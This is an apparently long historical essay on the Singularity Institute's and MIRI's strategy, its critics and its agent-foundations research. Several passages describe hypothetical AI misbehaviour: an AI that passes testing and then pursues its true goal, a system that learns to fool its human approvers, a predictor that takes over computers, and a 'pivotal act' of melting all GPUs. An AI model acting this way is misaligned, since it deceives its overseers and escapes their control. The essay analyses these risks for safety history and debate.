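Goertzel, who was trying to build AGI and didn't want to delay, criticized the plan from the opposite direction. In 2008 the Institute and his company, Novamente, provided the first funding for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project based on Novamente's code. He took the title of Director of Research at the Institute, but OpenCog was the only project he directed there.

The 2004 rule should have prevented this, unless the Institute thought OpenCog was too far from success to be dangerous or that the rule covered only its own software. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, recalls that the relationship faded after Michael Vassar succeeded Emerson as head of the Institute. The Institute then decided OpenCog was outside its focus, and Goertzel gave up his title. He describes this without resentment and was still an adviser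 when he wrote about it.

Goertzel wrote the post after commenters on his blog told him that they hoped OpenCog would fail. One said that building an AGI without being certain it was safe was comparable to the Holocaust. The "scary idea" was that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a proof of safety will very probably end the human race. Goertzel had not found the argument set out clearly anywhere, so he put it together himself from four claims: most possible minds would not care about humans; human values are so complex and fragile that a rough copy of them would go wrong; hard takeoffs are fairly likely; and a hard takeoff that starts from an AI without provable safety will probably end badly.

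He found the claim about possible minds plausible and doubted the rest. Human values had changed a great deal over history and seemed to him fairly robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but probably not before an AI had clearly reached the level of a highly intelligent person, which it would do gradually. He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. The proof would depend on current physics, which might be wrong, and on a precise definition of safety, which nobody had. He suspected that any mind running on a realistic amount of computing power would be somewhat unpredictable. His own design for a provably safe AI, GOLEM, needed far too much computing power to be practical.

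He proposed building simple AGIs first, such as artificial toddlers and video game characters, and studying how they behaved. People could then decide, with much better knowledge, whether to go on to build a superhuman AI or pause.

Yudkowsky had answered a similar proposal on SL4 in 2004, when he called gradual development "a nice fantasy" in which people always see threats coming. He argued that an AI still below human level might become able to improve itself, or its owners might buy it a supercomputer, and the decade of safe experiments would never happen. Whether experimenting with Goertzel's toddler-level AIs is a sensible precaution or a fatal mistake therefore depends on the level of ability at which self-improvement takes off. Neither man had experimental evidence to settle this. AI systems have since become capable over years, in public, and researchers have learned a lot from studying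 the weaker ones. So far this fits Goertzel's expectation better, though he also thought that a hard takeoff could come later, from an AI at human level.

In January 2012 Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, opened a friendly debate with Goertzel. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) started from what they agreed on, including that humanity was unlikely to stop technological progress voluntarily.

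### Why the plan outlasted its critics

The Institute's one clear change of strategy in these years was to drop OpenCog, after the change of director. Goertzel mentions no result from OpenCog and no new argument that would explain the timing. He is recalling events he was involved in, but his account does not flatter him, and it suggests that the cause was social.

By contrast, the Institute had heard a detailed case for regulation by 2003 and rejected it. Most of the reasons it gave concerned how AI would work and how little officials would understand. MIRI therefore already knew the general case for political control when it turned to governments twenty years later.

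The Institute's funding and staffing gave it little reason to reconsider the plan. Its donors were paying for research on Friendly AI, and the researcher they paid had written the plan. No one on the development team was assigned to argue for an alternative. This does not show that the donors influenced his views, which he held before most of them donated.

Most well-informed outsiders were not persuaded. Goertzel named the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil as people who knew the Institute's thinking well and did not accept the scary idea. Bostrom agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity, but like GiveWell, he did not accept the Institute's estimate of the risk.

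The Institute had committed itself in advance only to when it would start, and never said when it would give up. A deadline for the theory, or a required number of programmers, would have forced it to reconsider Hibbard's and Wei Dai's alternatives.

### The argument reopened in 2025

Twenty-one years after his post to SL4, Wei Dai (2025) argued in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that MIRI's plan, as it stood around 2013, was bad even given what people knew at the time. MIRI dropped the plan mainly because alignment proved so hard, but he thought it would have been bad even if alignment had been easy.

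He objected that the plan relied on MIRI's own controversial answers to old questions in moral philosophy. He also argued that a small team could not expect to find every hidden flaw in its design, so only a reckless team would switch the AI on. Success would give a few people enormous power, and most of the world would have refused permission if asked. He compared the problem with cryptography, where experts have published proofs that a system is secure and others have broken it years later, because the proof made a false assumption about what an attacker could do. Those proofs had public review, which MIRI's need for speed and secrecy would have prevented.

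Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that this was only half of an argument, though he described his comment as about three-quarters honest opinion and the rest devil's advocacy. As he understood it, the case for the plan had always been that it was very bad and everything else was worse. Somebody would eventually build a superintelligence, and a large international project would have the same hidden flaws, concentration of power and lack of consent. He did not think amplifying human intelligence would help either, because existing geniuses had done more to advance dangerous AI than to make it safe.

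Byrnes is right to compare the plan with its alternatives, but he assumes that delay can achieve little. If people could have postponed AGI for decades, a plan to build it first would have been much harder to defend. In 2004 nobody knew whether they could, and the Institute was not trying to find out. It was already clear that two people were very unlikely to finish first. Yudkowsky wrote that December that being the best project "counts for absolutely nothing" unless the project is also adequate, and his own was failing that test. The Institute's research was easier to justify than its attempt to build AGI first, because a theory of Friendliness would be useful to whoever built the AI.

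Wei Dai also blamed the plan for drawing DeepMind and OpenAI into the race. His evidence concerns DeepMind. Shane Legg first heard of AGI in a talk that Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Byrnes pointed out that Yudkowsky could have given talks and made introductions without planning to build anything, and that the talk came before he believed AI was dangerous. DeepMind also took a very different technical approach, and Byrnes guessed that its founders never saw MIRI as a competitor. So Yudkowsky probably helped DeepMind get started, but more through publicity and contacts than through the plan. In 2004, Wei Dai had himself asked for more publicity, though about the dangers of AI.

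He also claimed that the plan made it harder for people calling for a pause to get attention. The post contains no examples of this, and a commenter asked for some.

The longest dispute was over the post's original claim that MIRI had meant to take over the world. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected. He said he had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about ten years, and the plan he knew was to make technical progress on alignment, build a public research field and help important decision-makers think more clearly. He acknowledged that MIRI might have had other intentions during its years of confidential research. After rereading the old discussions, he found it more plausible that people had argued for building the AI and against amplification, which now seemed to him much more promising.

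Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, brought up the later plan for a task AGI. She remembered colleagues discussing what such an AI should do to stop others from building dangerous ones, such as melting all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. When she suggested using AI to make billions of dollars, they told her the action had to be much bigger. She did not claim that MIRI definitely meant to do this itself, because it was unclear how much influence the researchers thought they had. Wei Dai changed his wording to "a world-altering Friendly AI". He guessed that Habryka had met people with different intentions, and that Yudkowsky was the most eager to build something himself and the most powerful person at MIRI.

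Habryka's memories begin around the time the disputed plan was ending, so they are poor evidence about the years before. The bulletin makes clear that in 2004 the Institute meant to build the first AGI itself. In 2013 MIRI was still writing that Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI "or at least, a functional equivalent" creating Friendly AI. Whether this amounts to taking over the world depends on who would have been in charge. Under the 2004 design, the AI would have had enough power to shape humanity's future and would have used it for what people would want on reflection, not for what the programmers wanted. But the programmers alone would have decided when to switch it on.

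## From recruiting and public events to mathematics, 2003–2013

In April 2003 Yudkowsky told SL4 that the Singularity Institute needed very able programmers, and he proposed to attract them by writing a book on rationality, the skill of reaching accurate beliefs and acting sensibly on them. For most of the next ten years the Institute put more effort into finding people and money than into the theory of Friendly AI. In 2013 it dropped almost everything except mathematics.

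The Institute had already planned most of that change when Karnofsky published a long, detailed criticism of the organization, eleven months before the change was announced. His criticism was therefore probably not the main cause.

### What the outreach was for

By May 2004 the Singularity Institute had an advocacy director, Michael Anissimov, as well as an executive director, so as many people worked on management and publicity as on designing the AI. In 2005 it moved to California, closer to technology companies and their investors.

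The Institute and Kurzweil started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference, in 2006 to make the subject respectable. In *The Singularity Wars*, Fox describes it as the Institute's main publicity tool, because well-known technologists tacitly endorsed the Institute by agreeing to speak. They talked about whatever interested them, often something other than the danger from AI. By 2011 the Summit drew about 1,000 people and made a small profit.

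Muehlhauser explained in a comment under Fox's essay that Yudkowsky wrote about rationality because the Institute, when it wrote about advanced technology, didn't find enough people who could think sensibly about the future. Yudkowsky set out to build a community devoted to good thinking, and returned to AI once he had one. He wrote hundreds of essays, known as the Sequences, first on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with Hanson, and then, from 2009, on LessWrong. LessWrong banned discussion of AI for its first weeks, and the Institute had to exempt its own notice, *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns*, from the ban.

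The 2003 post shows that Yudkowsky had the idea years before he knew whether it would work. This supports Muehlhauser's 2013 account, although Muehlhauser had some reason by then to present a long detour as a plan.

The visiting fellows programme was meant to turn LessWrong readers into colleagues. In the summer of 2009, fifteen readers gathered in a house in Santa Clara to work on projects that might reduce the risk of human extinction (Salamon, 2009, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*). Anna Salamon, who managed the programme, then began taking fellows year-round.

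### What it supplied

LessWrong soon had over 100,000 visitors a month and local groups in more than two dozen cities. Yudkowsky also wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel in which Harry thinks like a scientist. By 2013, when Muehlhauser asked useful newcomers how they had found the organization, they most often named the novel.

The Summit brought in Tomer Kagan, who became a donor and board member, and the philosopher David Chalmers, who later wrote two papers on the singularity. It was less successful at winning endorsements. Karnofsky watched Thiel and Kurzweil, the Institute's most famous supporters, speak at Summits and thought neither agreed with the Institute. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to think that safety depended on transparency and strong institutions.

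The outreach produced very few researchers. In late 2011 a LessWrong reader remarked that several years of blogging had apparently not brought the Institute a single full-time researcher on Friendly AI. The person who replied did not dispute this, but explained that talented mathematicians and programmers were showing interest and had no research team to join. Yudkowsky was the obvious person to lead a team, but he was busy writing the material meant to recruit its members.

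Some of the recruiting probably put people off. An early page called "So you want to be a seed AI programmer" warned that the best programmers in the world might not be good enough. jefftk (2017) reports in *Yudkowsky and MIRI* that he first took the page for a parody, and that a machine-learning researcher thought a crank had written it.

Staff and supporters later disagreed about what the fellowship had been for. In the comments on Karnofsky's 2012 criticism, one person recalled that it was largely meant to develop people who could take over useful jobs, including management. Another doubted this. He remembered an internal scoring system that gave fellows points for conference papers and popularity on LessWrong, but none for improving the organization. The only administrative work that earned points was cleaning the house and giving people lifts. When he offered to help run the Institute,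 someone told him that he was "too competent" and should start another business. The scoring system is better evidence of what the Institute wanted at the time than anyone's later account of the fellowship's purpose.

It was reasonable for the Institute to change how it recruited, since writing directly about AI had attracted too few people. The new method attracted donors, readers and eventually a capable director. But the Institute never decided how many recruits or how much money it needed to start the research.

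### A critic and a donor in 2011

Karnofsky's doubts were public by June 2010, but GiveWell readers also learned that he would attend that year's Summit and thought others should consider going. In February 2011 he asked the staff what everyone was doing. Yudkowsky was turning his essays into two books. Salamon and a colleague, Carl Shulman, were trying to get the group's ideas into academic journals. The group was also doing some research, including on how a program can keep rewriting its own code without changing its goal. The organization cost about $500,000 a year. The staff had no immediate plans for more money, but thought a team to build a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year.

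Karnofsky told the staff he accepted many of their most controversial views, including that an unfriendly AI could end humanity. But he doubted they were the right team, because they had few achievements that would impress an outsider. He also thought people with rare insight into AGI ought to be able to sell something harmless along the way, such as speech recognition software. The staff answered that discoveries useful for building AGI might be dangerous to publish. They admitted they had changed direction a lot, giving Flare as an example, and agreed it was fair for an outsider to wait for results.

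They also suggested that he look at Jaan Tallinn, who had spent several days around San Francisco searching for someone with a good rebuttal to the Institute's ideas, found no one, and become a donor. Karnofsky phoned him in May, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, joined the call. In the published record of the call (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Tallinn credits the Institute above all with pointing out the problem. But when Karnofsky asked whether he would rather it raised awareness or developed tools, he said, "Clearly tools are more valuable than awareness." One tool he had in mind was a tripwire, a hidden mechanism that would shut down an AGI if it began to behave unexpectedly.

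Karnofsky compared this to designing Facebook before anyone had built the internet. Tallinn put the chance of people dying in an AGI disaster at 10% or more, and said it was like having a terminal disease. He argued that even if this wasn't the ideal time to look for a cure, doing nothing was much worse. Amodei was not sure that anyone understood the disease. He suspected that the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were too vague to apply to whatever actually happened.

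The two men went on arguing by email until late June, mostly about why an AGI should act in the world at all. Google Maps finds a good route and displays it, but it doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky imagined an AGI built the same way. Given a fixed set of data *D*, it would find the action

*A*\* = argmax over *A* of *U*(*f*(*A*, *D*)),

where *f* predicts what would happen if someone took action *A*, and *U* scores the result by what the user asked for. The program would then print *A*\* with an explanation and stop.

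Tallinn worried about *f* because a program able to predict the whole world might take over more computers to answer a very hard question. Somebody could also easily turn it into an agent by adding a short loop that repeatedly queries it for the best action and carries that action out. In his example, the query is which messages to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky thought *f* could be an ordinary calculation, a copy of human prediction running on better hardware. He agreed that such a program would be extremely dangerous, but his reason was that its owner could use it to take over the world, which a theory of Friendliness would not help prevent.

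Tallinn summed up Karnofsky's view as at least 99% confidence that three things would all be true: the first AGI would be of this kind, it would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to make another kind of AGI. If the three are independent, each would have to be about 99.7% likely. Tallinn put the probability of all three below 10% because so many things had to go right. Karnofsky replied that this was not exactly his position, though perhaps close enough. He also thought it more likely that people working with narrow AI would make the Institute's research obsolete before an AGI existed.

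Later evidence weakened one of Karnofsky's supporting arguments. He expected people to work out the prediction algorithm themselves, as he thought they had done for chess, and doubted that a program could find it by trial and error. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, given only the rules of chess, learned to play far better than any human by playing against itself.

### The plan of August 2011

The Singularity Institute finished its strategic plan two months after the last email. Its first priority was to solve open problems in Friendly AI theory. The institute wanted to hand rationality training over to another organization so that it could concentrate on this research, and it expected Yudkowsky to return to Friendly AI after finishing his books. If donations grew by $500,000, it would hire two more full-time researchers and run a summer programme for students who had qualified for Mathematical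 Olympiad training.

The plan came nine months before Karnofsky's main criticism, so the intention to do more research cannot have come from that criticism, though he had already given the staff an early version of his complaints in February. The plan was still mostly about outreach, with four headings on research and nine on attracting people and money, including one on expanding the Summit to other countries.

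Muehlhauser, who was not yet on the staff, put more than a hundred hours into the plan. The Institute hired him in September and made him executive director by the end of the year. He later told LessWrong readers that supporters were "anxious to see a shift from movement-building work to FAI [Friendly AI] research", and that he had been fighting for this shift since he became director. One reader was worried, writing that the Institute's big successes had all been in building a movement and that it might become less effective if it gave that up to satisfy donors with unrealistic expectations.

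### Karnofsky's criticism of May 2012

On 11 May 2012, Karnofsky explained in the LessWrong post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Institute. He had three objections to its argument.

First, Karnofsky thought that a Friendly AI would be extremely dangerous. Even if the Institute had a proof that its AI was Friendly, and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it, he put the chance of a catastrophe at over 90%. The proof could contain a mistake, the definition of safety could be wrong, or the AI could have a flawed picture of the world that caused trouble only later. By the Institute's own account, one such small error could be fatal. He also thought that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

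He also complained that the Institute ignored the difference between an agent, which acts on its conclusions, and a tool, his new name for the Google Maps kind of AGI. Nearly all existing software could run as a tool, so he thought AGI probably could too. People could then use a tool AGI to study how to make a safe agent. He had found almost nothing from the Institute that addressed this.

Karnofsky anticipated the objection that someone would build an agent anyway to gain power. He replied that a programmer that reckless would not slow down to use a theory of Friendliness, and that the remedy would be security measures to stop people from launching unsafe AIs. MIRI's present position is close to this, but in 2012 Karnofsky offered it as a reason to doubt the Institute's research.

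His last objection was that the Institute relied on too specific a scenario, because its theory would be useful only if AGI arrived in a sudden jump, before less general AI had changed the world or given people better ways to study the problem. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or meaningless. Overall, he expected the Institute's work to have no effect, but thought that any effect it did have would make extinction more likely.

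Karnofsky also criticized the organization itself. He wrote that it argued badly, had few impressive endorsements and avoided anything that would test its abilities. It seemed to think its people were unusually rational, and its supporters offered the Sequences as evidence. Karnofsky enjoyed the Sequences but did not accept them as proof, since someone can write good essays about basketball without being able to play. He thought outsiders could not tell whether the Institute was failing from its published goals, such as designing a new website and publishing more papers. It said its purpose was to develop Friendly AI, but it spent most of its time on other things. A large theft in 2009 also bothered him. He advised donors to withhold their money for now.

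He said he might change his mind if he saw a good official reply, better achievements or better endorsements, and he offered to read up to 50,000 words of reply. Some years later he came to support funding MIRI.

### What the Institute conceded

Muehlhauser, who read a draft before Karnofsky posted it, agreed that each complaint was either correct, especially about past competence, or something the Institute had never clearly answered. In the comments he was harsher than Karnofsky, writing that the Institute had gone eleven years without a strategic plan, proper expense tracking or a working donor database, all of which he had found described in *Nonprofits for Dummies*. When he became director and phoned the Institute's advisers, most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He did not think money had been the obstacle. Yudkowsky replied that he had known he couldn't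 run the organization, and that the people he hoped would run it had not succeeded either.

They conceded less about the argument. In July, Muehlhauser published *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012), which also summarized Yudkowsky's separate answer about tool AGI. Yudkowsky argued that a tool AGI and an agent would be much more alike inside than they appear from outside. Both need a model of the world, and both need someone who can read the mathematics and foresee what the program will do. He argued that calling the program a tool does not make that mathematics easier to get right, though he allowed in a comment that tools might be somewhat safer.

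Muehlhauser added that agents are more powerful than tools, so people would have a strong incentive to build them. Even if six teams carefully built only tools, a seventh could build an agent and destroy the world. Both men have turned out to be partly right. AI companies first sold their most capable systems mainly as programs that answer questions, as Karnofsky expected, and then gave them the ability to act.

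Muehlhauser agreed with Karnofsky about the danger of a supposedly Friendly AI and listed further ways it could go wrong. He thought not trying to build a Friendly AI would be worse, because somebody would then almost certainly build an unfriendly one.

He answered the charge that the scenario was too specific by arguing more broadly that machines will eventually do most of the work people do, and won't necessarily do what people want. Research can improve the odds but may take a long time, so it should start now. This argument doesn't require a hard takeoff. It is easier to defend than the Institute's original case, but it supports less. It is a reason to employ experts on the dangers of AI, but it doesn't establish whether they should study the mathematics of self-modifying programs.

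Muehlhauser granted that the Institute had few good endorsements and had hardly tried to get them. He also thought its staff, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality. He rejected the idea of commercial products because he thought they would distract from the main work. He said the Institute had to build a movement first because a Friendly AI team needed at least a few million dollars a year and enough gifted, altruistic people to choose from, and until very recently the Institute had neither. If that was its reasoning, it would have turned to research once it had the money and the people, even without Karnofsky's criticism.

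### Nothing but research

In late 2012 the Institute spun off its rationality training as the Center for Applied Rationality. Singularity University, a separate organization that teaches about new technology, bought the Summit and the "Singularity" brand, and the Institute renamed itself MIRI. In April 2013, MIRI (2013) announced in *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* that it had once done three things but was now "doing one thing: research". It considered the short-term goals of the 2011 plan largely accomplished.

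The research was now to be mathematical. This was a separate decision, because much of what the Institute had published until then was about strategy, such as when AGI might arrive and how governments or companies might respond. Muehlhauser later said that he changed his mind about which kind to emphasize at the beginning of 2013. He gave several reasons that October, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014):

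- Nobody else was going to make technical progress on Friendly AI.
- Some strategic questions could be answered only by trying to design such an AI, for example how much harder it is to build a Friendly AI than an AGI that turns out worse than useless.
- Technical problems attracted more intelligent people, who could then think about strategy as well.
- Academics took more notice of technical work.
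- Other groups, among them the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center for Applied Rationality, were now doing the work on strategy, community and training.

The Institute had been pointing out the lack of technical work elsewhere for a decade, so that lack cannot explain why it turned to mathematics when it did. The attention from academics, however, was new. The Institute had held a research workshop in November 2012, and when it published a draft of its first mathematical result, Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers commented within hours. In *Greetings from The Executive Director*, Muehlhauser wrote that it was exciting to see how much faster mathematics gained academic interest than philosophy or forecasting did. This was good evidence that the Institute could now attract mathematicians, but not that the mathematics would make AI safe.

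Some supporters doubted the kind of team MIRI had in mind. A commenter on *Building toward a Friendly AI team* understood the plan to be one philosophical thinker like Yudkowsky and a group of mathematicians, and asked who would catch the philosopher's mistakes. The commenter thought MIRI shouldn't build the team at all unless it could find a second such thinker.

### The conversation of October 2013

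Karnofsky was still unconvinced. On 27 October 2013 he met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, along with Amodei, by then a biophysicist at Stanford, and Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student in computer science. Karnofsky began by saying that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often talked about how bad MIRI's strategy was, without really knowing what MIRI was doing or why.

Yudkowsky said that MIRI should do the job because civilization wasn't dealing with the problem and he didn't expect it to start. MIRI did not have to build the AI itself, but he had never had much hope that it could hand its results to a careless AGI project thirty years later and make that project's AI safe. He thought the builders would have to care about safety from the start, far more than any existing project did. This requirement greatly reduced the number of people who could use MIRI's research. Muehlhauser also thought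 that the easiest route to AGI was probably a huge improvised mixture of machine learning and narrow AI, quite unlike the carefully designed system MIRI was studying.

Steinhardt doubted that safety had to be built in from the ground up, or that mathematicians had the best skills for the work. He thought statistical methods, which learn from data and tolerate errors, were more likely to reach human-level AI than logical ones. Much of the discussion was about whether testing could make such a system safe.

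Yudkowsky trusted testing under the right conditions. If he drew a thousand good items at random from a barrel, he would put the chance that the next one was bad at less than one in a thousand. But a superintelligence would not be another draw from the same barrel. He returned to his earlier example of an AI whose real goal is smiles, which might make people happy 10,000 times in testing, then stop needing happy people once it could produce smiling faces directly.

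Amodei and Steinhardt found this implausible. They thought the AI would need a detailed understanding of people to make them smile in the first place, and that a system with such a crude goal would probably break down long before it was dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can notice false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but mistaken values would not make any prediction fail. If something changed a tenth of its values, he argued, the AI could not use the other nine-tenths to detect the error.

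Steinhardt agreed that an AI can't derive what to value from facts about the world alone. But he thought it would learn human moral concepts anyway to predict people, and that the difficulty would be connecting those concepts to its actions. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would learn a concept of whatever makes people approve, including ways of fooling them. This is a serious objection to training an AI on human approval, but it doesn't show that MIRI's kind of mathematics was the solution.

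They also disagreed about how to involve other researchers. According to MIRI's summary (2014), Karnofsky and Amodei thought it was relatively easy to get people to do useful work on safety, while Yudkowsky thought it was hard. Amodei and Steinhardt believed academics could take a problem described in plain English and formalize it themselves. Yudkowsky thought MIRI would have to solve 50% or 80% of a problem before anyone else could work on it. The summary is a reliable guide to these positions because Steinhardt wrote the first draft, Yudkowsky supplied his own side, and MIRI published it only when everyone was satisfied.

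The conversation did not change MIRI's direction. In a 2014 update, MIRI said it had become more confident in its 2013 strategy and planned to cut its public outreach further.

### Whether the criticism caused the change

Karnofsky asked for several things that the Institute was already planning, and for others that it never did.

| Change | In the August 2011 plan? | In Karnofsky's 2012 criticism? | Outcome |
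|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rationality training | Yes | He noted that it was under way | Late 2012 |
| Better management and accounts | Yes | Yes | Under way before his post |
| Research ahead of outreach | Yes, but with a great deal of outreach | Yes | 2013 |
| Giving up the Summit | No, the plan was to expand it | No | By early 2013 |
| Concentrating on mathematics | Only in part | No, he expected the theory to be irrelevant | 2013 |
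| Commercial products | No | Yes | Never |
| Treating tool AI as the likely form of AGI | No | Yes | Never |

The Institute adopted neither of the proposals that only Karnofsky had made. It chose mathematics against his advice, since he had argued that the theory would probably be useless and might do harm. So his criticism did not cause the 2013 change.

Karnofsky's post may have sped up parts of the Institute's change in strategy. It certainly got the Institute to write down answers it had never published, and it could have made donors more impatient for research. But Muehlhauser had been reforming the management since 2011, and nothing he or Yudkowsky wrote in reply suggests that they made any decision sooner because of the post.

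Changes in staff and funding explain more. The main drafter of the 2011 plan became director within months and carried out much of it. Donors wanted research, as Tallinn had told Karnofsky in May 2011, and the supporters brought in by LessWrong and the Summit made the research easier to pay for. Muehlhauser was open about several of these motives, which makes his account more believable. They were sensible reasons to do research, but most would have applied equally to another technical programme.

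People outside MIRI who knew its reasoning were divided. Tallinn supported technical work, while Karnofsky, Amodei and Steinhardt took the dangers of AI seriously but thought MIRI had chosen the wrong kind of technical work. In 2012 Karnofsky had complained that the Institute set no goals by which anyone could measure its progress. A year later it committed itself almost entirely to mathematics, and at the October meeting Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser defended that choice at length without naming a result or a date that would lead them to give it up.

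## Two research programmes and why each was wound down, 2013–2020

From 2013 MIRI worked mainly on agent foundations, the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner should think, decide and modify itself when it is part of the world it reasons about. In 2016 it also announced a machine learning agenda, which it shelved a little over a year later. In 2017 it moved its main effort to a confidential engineering project, then abandoned that project in December 2020. MIRI never formally stopped work on agent foundations in these years, but its leaders came to see other work as more promising.

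### Why theory came first

MIRI set out its programme in 2014 in *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*. The central challenge was to design an AI that would reliably pursue its objectives, even in situations its programmers had never imagined. The other two challenges were to make the AI tolerant of human mistakes and to specify the right objectives. MIRI concentrated on reliable design because it offered the most questions that researchers could already work on. That was a sensible way to choose a starting point, but it doesn't show that the builders of AGI would need the answers.

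MIRI wanted the answers to help researchers think clearly, and did not expect them to be a blueprint. Nate Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, called this aim "deconfusion" in *2018 Update* (2018). At ten, he could not think clearly about why infinity plus eight is still infinity, and neither could the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he could, because he had learned the concepts that later mathematicians worked out. He thought that people were still as confused about ideas such as "optimization" as they had been about infinity before those concepts existed. Yudkowsky compared the situation to planning a Moon landing before anyone had invented calculus.

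Soares also had a practical reason, which was that he expected AGI to involve early choices that a team could not easily repair at the end, like one made in the programming language C. In the early 1970s, its designers chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. The choice seemed minor, but it was still causing security holes decades later.

### An AI that cannot trust its successor

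Yudkowsky had wanted a proof that an AI's goals would survive a billion changes to its own code. Each change in effect creates a new agent, which the old one has to trust. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls an agent "tiling" if it keeps producing similar or better versions of itself, like a repeated pattern on a floor.

Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms *T*, that the action is safe. It is thinking of building a faster successor that will follow the same rule with the same axioms. It can't list the successor's future actions, because the successor will think of things that it hasn't. It therefore has to argue in general terms:

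1. The successor will take an action only after proving from *T* that the action is safe.
2. Whatever *T* proves is true.
3. So everything the successor does will be safe.

The obstacle is step 2. Write □*P* for "*T* proves *P*". Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, says that

if *T* proves (□*P* → *P*), then *T* proves *P*.

If the AI could prove step 2 for every statement, it could prove step 2 for "0 = 1". By the theorem, it could then prove that 0 = 1, so its axioms would be inconsistent. With sound axioms, it can rely on the successor's proof about a particular action only if it could already have proved that action safe. But the point of building a cleverer successor is to get answers the first AI can't work out.

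The AI could give its successor weaker axioms, which it can prove reliable from its own stronger ones. But the successor would have to give the next version still weaker axioms, so the AI would lose reasoning power with every rewrite.

Real AI systems rarely act on proofs. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong noted that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities (recounted in Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, *Understanding Trust*, 2025). He did not show that such agents would trust their successors. To study whether they would, MIRI needed a theory of probability for mathematical statements.

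### Pricing an unproved claim

Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so every mathematical claim has a probability of 0 or 1. In 2016 a MIRI team led by Scott Garrabrant developed logical induction, a way to give sensible probabilities to claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

The method simulates a market in which the traders are small programs. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true, and its price is the claim's probability. Take the claim that a certain digit of π, far beyond any yet calculated, is a 7. Suppose a share costs 30 cents. About a tenth of the known digits are 7s, so a trader sells 1,000 shares, each in a claim about a different distant digit, and collects $300. When the market eventually calculates those digits, the trader pays out on about 100 of them and keeps about $200. If the price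 were 5 cents, a trader could instead buy 1,000 shares for $50 and collect about $100. Neither strategy makes money at 10 cents, so the price settles there until the market calculates the digit.

Traders also keep related prices consistent. The digit is between 0 and 9, so if one share in each of the ten possibilities costs $1.20 in total, a trader can sell the set and be certain of paying out only $1. The ten prices must therefore add up to $1, even while nobody knows the digit.

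The exact condition is that no trader that calculates its trades reasonably fast can keep its possible losses below a fixed sum while its possible winnings grow without limit. The team proved that a single program can set prices that meet this condition against all such traders at once. Roughly speaking, such a program also learns to trust its own future prices, which avoids part of the problem with Löb's theorem.

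The guarantee applies only in the long run, and the program needs far too much computing power to be useful. Soares agreed that machine-learning researchers were not using it. He was excited because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to do this, even in principle.

### What the reviewers thought

In 2016 Open Philanthropy set out to assess the quality of MIRI's research. MIRI submitted five of its best recent results. Four technical advisers (Amodei, Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and Chris Olah) and eight outside academics shared the work of reviewing the four that existed as papers. The fifth, logical induction, was still unpublished, so MIRI presented it in person to Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risks. Dewey also spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's research agenda.

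Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on an agenda with little potential to reduce the danger from AI, compared with other research Open Philanthropy might support. Its advisers thought an unsupervised, intelligent graduate student could have produced about as much in one to three years. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning has produced most of the progress in AI since then. One paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on software that proves things about its own proofs, did impress its reviewer.

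Some of the advisers had dealt with MIRI before. Amodei and Steinhardt had told it in 2013 that they doubted its approach, and Christiano, the most optimistic adviser, had worked with it. But the outside academics were not much more impressed. MIRI had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion, whether or not the work was good. If that was right, the poor reviews were not evidence against the work, but MIRI then needed some other test that bad work would fail.

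Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations", after considering a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest so far. Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving it were mostly that few other people were working on the problem, that MIRI had described the problem early, and that the reviewers might be wrong. These reasons had little to do with the quality of the mathematics. Open Philanthropy also warned that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support in two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research.

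In his own assessment, published in 2017, Dewey gave a mature version of this research about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if there was little other alignment research, and about a 10% chance once he allowed for the alternatives. He knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete set of axioms for reasoning to design or repair a real AI system. He thought training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of was more promising. Soares replied that theory had helped before, since probability theory explains why many machine-learning methods work. Dewey still wanted somebody to fund MIRI at roughly its existing size, because a 10% chance was valuable and few others would pay for the work.

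Later that year Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, mainly because an unnamed machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had reviewed logical induction very positively. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) adds that, on balance, its advisers' views still left it sceptical. Annual funding rose to two and a half times its previous level, although the average opinion had barely changed. This makes sense for a funder looking for a small chance of something extremely valuable, but the size of the grant is a poor measure of what experts thought, because the more experts read a piece of work, the more likely it is that one of them will love it.

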